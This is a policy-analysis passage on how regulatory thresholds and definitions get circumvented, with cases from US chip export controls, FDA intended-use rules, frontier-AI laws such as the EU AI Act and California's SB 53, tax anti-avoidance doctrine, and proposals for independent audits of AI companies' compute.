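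In October 2023, BIS stopped using the speed of the data link and added a "performance density" threshold to preempt future workarounds, according to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*. Density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so the A100, at 826 square millimetres, has a density of about 6.0. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92.

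Dropping the link-speed criterion was enough to capture the A800 and H800, because both chips have a TPP above 4,800, although officials said that the density threshold would capture them, as Export Compliance Daily reports. The density threshold was more useful against the next likely move, buying a larger number of smaller chips. BIS also created a tier below the full licence, in which exporters to China had to notify the government and wait up to 25 days for an answer. This tier began at a TPP of 2,400 for most modern chips, or 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2.

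The table applies both rules to four Nvidia chips.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Data link (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Free | Licence |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Free | Free |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Its TPP was 32 below the notification tier, and Nvidia gave it a fast data link again because the rule no longer measured link speed. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, but a few months later it agreed to let sales resume.

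Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) described the 2023 changes as a signal to chip designers not to bother making powerful chips for China, because "The rules will catch up". The government did restrict the A800 and the H20, but took about a year each time, and Nvidia sold the chips in the meantime.

CSET thinks officials probably wanted to lower the TPP threshold to 1,600, but this alone would have restricted many harmless products, including gaming chips and discontinued models. BIS therefore added the density measure and asked whether a chip was "designed or marketed" for data centres. This put a description back into a numerical rule, but relabelling a chip is not enough to escape it. BIS also considers features such as a high-bandwidth connection socket, and even a gaming chip requires notification if its TPP reaches 4,800. Nvidia then made a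 slightly slower version of its best gaming chip for China, with a TPP just under 4,800.

The rules also block some attempts to avoid them by restructuring. A manufacturer has to add up the TPP of the chips on a circuit board, so two chips with a TPP of 3,000 count as 6,000 together. Since 2023 the licence requirement has also applied to purchases by foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. But CSET pointed out at the time that Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips from foreign cloud providers.

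BIS took three years to address this. On 16 November 2026 it issued an interim rule, which it told CBS News should prevent companies from using remote computing to get around the restrictions (*After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI chips*, 2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that chip exporters and data centres must now investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. This is much harder than multiplying 312 by 16 to calculate a chip's performance. Exporters also need licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and have 90 days to get them for pending sales.

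Earlier in the year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had relaxed the rules for sales to China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, meets these limits, and AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, only just does.

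The conditions make another chip like the A800 unlikely. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a manufacturer cannot design a new one to qualify. The exporter must explain any change to the chip's specifications since launch, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. Shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States.

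Even with exact limits, companies could not predict whether they could sell. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said the official in charge of BIS pressed staff to speed up approvals. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter but had stopped shipping them by November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

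The 10^25 and 10^26 tests for AI models are open to the same small redesigns as the chip limits. They are also harder to check, because a laboratory can measure a chip's TPP but usually only the developer knows how much compute went into training a model. Splitting a training job between cloud providers may still be detectable, and in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist propose a way for providers to spot it.

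### Purpose, as stated or as inferred

High-risk status under the EU AI Act depends largely on the purpose that a provider states in its own documents. US medical device law also depends on intended use, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer it from much more. The FDA's regulation refers to the "objective intent" of the people responsible for a product's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from what they say, how they designed the product and the circumstances in which they sell it, so a disclaimer on the box is only one piece of evidence.

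Suppose the vendor of the hiring program describes it as a general tool for sorting documents. An authority that used the FDA's approach could point out that the program has a field for years of experience, that its similarity score compares each document with a job advertisement, and that nine in ten customers are human resources departments. To fall outside the definition, the vendor would have to change the product or its customers, which would cost more than rewording the description.

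This approach could cover too much if every foreseeable use counted as intended. For example, a company that makes spreadsheet software surely knows that some employers use it to rank applicants. Under a 2021 change to its regulation, the FDA will not treat a company as intending an unapproved use of an approved device solely because the company knows that doctors use it that way. An AI law could similarly require some evidence besides knowledge, such as a feature designed for recruiters.

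Much still depends on the agency. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to Whoop, whose wristband estimated the wearer's blood pressure. Whoop called this a wellness feature, and products intended only to encourage a healthy lifestyle can fall outside the device rules. The FDA answered that estimating blood pressure is inherently linked to diagnosing high or low blood pressure, regardless of Whoop's disclaimers.

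In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products. A non-invasive wearable that estimates blood pressure can now count as a wellness product if its maker intends the readings only for wellness use and meets conditions, such as not presenting them as a diagnosis or a guide to treatment. How the maker presents the readings therefore matters more than it seemed to six months earlier. The new policy exempts many people's fitness trackers from medical regulation, but a worried user may still treat a reading as a diagnosis.

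The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision-support software in the same month. A 2016 statute excludes from the device rules some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation and do not have to rely primarily on the software. It does not exclude software that analyses medical images. The exclusion explains the argument, cited by Yew and colleagues, that a company can sometimes avoid the device rules by putting a doctor or nurse at the end of the process.

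Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that offered one specific recommendation generally counted as a device, while software that offered a list of options might not. That gave developers a reason to add a second option that no sensible doctor would choose. In its 2026 guidance, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software with a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Developers no longer need to add the extra option, but more software now reaches doctors without FDA review.

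Inferring purpose from all the evidence protects better against relabelling than relying on the provider's statement, but it gives companies less certainty because an agency can change how it reads the same evidence. The European Commission's draft guidelines already do this in part by letting marketing override a disclaimer. The Act could go further by basing the Article 6(3) exemptions, and other provisions that use "intended to", on what a system does.

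### Company-based triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers as companies, regardless of any one model's properties. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, on AI research and development meant to produce models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. They present the figure as an illustration and suggest that a law could count only spending on compute.

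They argue in part that training compute is becoming harder to define. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and it is unclear whether the repeated work should count twice. If a model keeps learning after release, all the compute used to run it might count as training. They also pointed out that OpenAI's "mini" models were very capable but were probably trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models has since made this objection much stronger.

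A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would have a different weakness. If a company took on new duties whenever it found that its model could help make a weapon, it would have a reason not to test for that ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulation should produce information about such dangers, so whether it applies should not depend on a company having already found them.

With a company-based trigger, nobody has to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. A covered developer could report at regular intervals on major capabilities or dangerous behaviour in any of its models, and report major decisions in between. Anthropic would then have to report on a powerful Claude model whether it took 5 × 10^25 operations to train or 5 × 10^26. California's law requires a release report only for the model trained with 5 × 10^26.

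The spending test would also cover a start-up that spends $2 billion a year on research and has no revenue. Under California's $500 million revenue test, that company avoids the heavier duties. The spending test would not cover small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American firms are developing AI at the frontier.

A company could still try to relabel its spending. If it spent $1.05 billion on covered research, it would need to move only $50 million into another category, such as customer support, to get below the threshold, whereas a company that spent $10 billion could not plausibly move $9 billion. Tax law may discourage relabeling a little, because American companies can claim credits for research and would not want to relabel too much of it. But the two laws define research differently, so a company might be able to claim the credit and still stay below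 the threshold.

The objection that Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss most directly is that a developer might restructure, for example by dividing $1.8 billion of research equally between two subsidiaries. They answer that courts and regulators already have ways to group such companies. In labour law, for example, courts can treat nominally separate businesses as one employer, and banking regulators look for common control. They also expect attempts to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. Two independent companies that each spent $900 million on a joint project would be harder to group, so the law would need to cover companies that act together as well as those with the same owner.

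California already includes affiliates' revenue when it counts a developer's revenue. Doing the same for training compute would close the possible gap for subsidiaries that divide a training run among themselves.

The more serious objection is that a company-based trigger covers too few developers. A small firm that distils a frontier model, or removes another model's safeguards by fine-tuning, might never spend close to $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities could spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. They would still regulate the largest developers separately, because the most advanced models may bring new risks.

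They also mention a compromise in which the law would cover all of a developer's risky activities once it had trained one model above 10^26 operations. California could adopt this with a fairly small change to SB 53. The law would then cover that developer's less compute-intensive models, but would still miss a developer that had never crossed the threshold.

### Designation and updating

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission designate models that it considers dangerous, even if they fall below the 10^25 threshold. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The Act's criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark performance, ability to work autonomously and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a large effect on the European market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it.

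The Commission could therefore still designate a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations if that model could do the same things as larger ones. Renaming the model or dividing its training between subsidiaries would not help the developer much, because the Commission can look at what the model does. After designation, the developer knows for certain that the definition covers its model. It can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new reasons.

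Before designation, a developer has to guess how officials will weigh the criteria, and officials may know too little to act. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators like compute because they can track the resources that go into large training runs and roughly predict what the resulting models will be able to do. Caputo also sees growing evidence that progress no longer depends mainly on larger pretraining runs. If so, the Commission will have to rely more on designation, and it often won't be able to judge a model until the model exists.

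The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold and the criteria by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. This is much faster than amending the Act.

California considered giving its Attorney General a similar power but rejected the idea, leaving any change to SB 53's definitions to the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists removing this power and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among several changes made to address opponents' concerns.

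Updating the threshold through the legislature could be slow. If the Department of Technology recommends a new threshold on 1 January 2027 and the legislature passes it that September, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, a threshold that was right when recommended would be three times too high by the time it took effect.

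There are good reasons to leave the decision to legislators. The Attorney General enforces SB 53, and a company might reasonably object if the same office could bring it under the law and then sue it. Companies also need time to prepare. But the legislature could have given the power to the Department of Technology and kept a right to object, as the EU did.

American case law would further limit a federal agency's power to change the definition. As the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and they now expect clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Congress would therefore have to say plainly that an agency may change the definition, and preferably how far.

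Discretion can also help companies, as in the reported pressure on BIS staff over chip licences. An official who can designate a model can decline to do so after a call from its developer. Requiring officials to publish their reasons for either decision would make such influence harder to hide.

### Anti-avoidance rules in tax

Tax authorities have more experience of artificial arrangements than any AI regulator. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted to take some shares out of a company she owned without paying the tax on a dividend. She created a second company, had the first one transfer the shares to it, and dissolved it six days after creating it, so that she received the shares as part of a corporate reorganisation. Each step followed the statute, but the US Supreme Court ruled against her in 1935 because the second company had no business purpose.

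American courts developed this reasoning into the economic-substance doctrine, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction counts for tax purposes only if it passes both parts of a test:

1. It changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from its effect on federal income tax.
2. The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it besides that tax effect.

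A taxpayer who fails owes the tax and a penalty of 20% of the underpayment, or 40% if they did not disclose the relevant facts. Good faith is no defence to the penalty.

Britain's general anti-abuse rule, which dates from 2013, applies to an arrangement if a main purpose was to get a tax advantage and the arrangement is "abusive". An arrangement is abusive if nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action under the relevant tax provisions. This double use of "reasonable" protects arrangements that sensible people disagree about. The tax authority must ask an independent panel for its opinion before it applies the rule, and a court must take that opinion into account. Since 2016, taxpayers who lose have faced a penalty of 60% of the tax advantage.

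Both rules resemble the COMVIK method, under which the European patent boards give no credit for features that solve no technical problem. Tax judges similarly disregard steps that only save tax. The EU's Court of Justice reached a comparable result in the SCHUFA case without a special rule, by reading "decision" broadly enough to prevent circumvention.

It is hard to tell how much the tax rules have reduced avoidance. OECD economists, who studied several kinds of rule together, reported in 2017 that strong anti-avoidance rules were associated with less profit-shifting by multinational companies and with higher compliance costs. In Britain, official estimates of the tax lost to avoidance have fallen since 2013, but Parliament also began to make users of some schemes pay the disputed tax in advance and penalised those who sold the schemes. These measures may well have done more than the general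 rule. The general rule might also stop people from trying some schemes at all, which would leave no cases to count.

The loss of certainty is easier to see. In 2023 a federal court in Colorado applied the economic-substance rule to Liberty Global, a telecoms company that had used a series of transactions to exploit a gap in the 2017 tax reform. Liberty Global wanted a refund of about $110 million and argued that its steps followed the tax code. The judge saw no need to decide first whether the rule was relevant. In 2025, fifteen years after Congress wrote the rule into law, the US Tax Court disagreed, holding in another case that a court does have to decide this.

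Graham Aaronson, a barrister whose 2011 study led to the British rule, advised against a broad version because it would bring uncertainty to ordinary tax planning. The narrow version leaves more room for clever schemes that are merely doubtful.

An AI law could borrow the British test. Suppose the hiring vendor moves its scoring formula into a separate company with the same owner, and that company sells the formula to every customer who buys the CV reader. If the only plausible reason for the split is to keep each product outside the high-risk category, an authority could treat the two as one. The vendor would have a good defence if customers really wanted to buy them separately.

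Anti-avoidance rules are easier to apply in tax law, because a judge can compare the tax due with and without the arrangement. AI companies constantly change their products for technical reasons, so a regulator would often struggle to prove that avoiding the law was a main purpose of a change. A developer that stops training at 9.6 × 10^25 operations can say that further training was not worth the money. An anti-avoidance rule would therefore be most useful against restructuring that has no engineering purpose, and would do little about more efficient training.

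### Outside checks on classification

Any of these definitions works better if someone other than the company checks how the company applied it. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill, as the Assembly committee's analysis shows.

Some developers have since voluntarily given outsiders access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six employees of the evaluator METR access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organisations can publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

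If its agreement allows, an evaluator inside the company could compare the company's compute count with the training records, or read the logs after an accident that the company considers too minor to report. These arrangements are voluntary, so a company that wanted to misclassify its models could refuse to have an evaluator or choose one that would check less closely.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a more formal audit. They want to slow AI progress by limiting how much compute companies spend on making models more capable, so someone has to establish what each company's chips are doing. Under their plan, a company would:

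1. Log every job on its chips, with details such as who ran it and which data it used.
2. Classify each job as capabilities work or something else, using both AI and human reviewers.
3. Publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error.
4. Have an outside auditor verify them.

In the second step, the company classifies its own work, and it has an obvious reason to call capabilities research "safety". Dean and Larsen therefore count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This rule covers some useful safety research, but it leaves less room to dispute how work should be classified.

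They judge that the basic version of this proposed system would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reported spending 20% on capabilities might really be spending 26%. That could be accurate enough to verify a large slowdown, but a similar error in counting training compute would leave it unclear whether a model counted at 9.6 × 10^25 operations had crossed 10^26.

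Part of the plan is to publish descriptions of about 30 projects that the company did not classify as capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of that compute were misclassified, the chance that the sample included no misclassified project would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. If only 2% were misclassified, the chance would be about 55%, though a company that kept misclassifying projects would face a new sample every two weeks. These figures assume that a reader could recognise a misclassified project from its description, which may be the hardest part.

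The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute, such as 25%, on safety research and to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. This is meant to make relabelling unprofitable, because a company that labelled capabilities research as safety research would pay for work that its competitors could also use. Similarly, a patent applicant can reword a claim but may give up some protection by doing so. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety research to avoid revealing them.

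Outside checks at this level would be far too expensive for the hiring vendor with €8 million in revenue, so random tests by an authority are more realistic for small companies.

### The designs compared

The table assumes that somebody enforces each rule. "Strong" means the move would usually fail to take a product or company outside the law.

| Design | Against relabelling | Against restructuring | Against slight redesign | Can a company predict the result? | Main error in coverage |
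|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Strong if outsiders can measure it | Weak unless the law adds the parts together | Weak near the limit | Yes, until the number changes | Goes out of date |
| Purpose stated by the provider | Weak | Weak | Seldom tested, since new wording is cheaper | Mostly | Misses products with careful disclaimers |
| Purpose inferred from all the evidence | Fairly strong | Fair | Fair | Less well, since agencies change their reading | May cover general tools |
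| Company's research spending | Strong well above the limit | Strong if the law groups affiliates | Strong | Yes, except near the limit | Misses dangerous models from small developers |
| Designation by officials | Strong | Strong | Strong | Only after designation | Depends on what officials know and want |
| Anti-avoidance rule | Fair | Strong if the purpose is provable | Weak | Poorly | May cover arrangements with real business reasons |
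| Outside check, added to another design | Strong | Fair | Weak, since the change is real | Better than without one | Costs too much for small companies |
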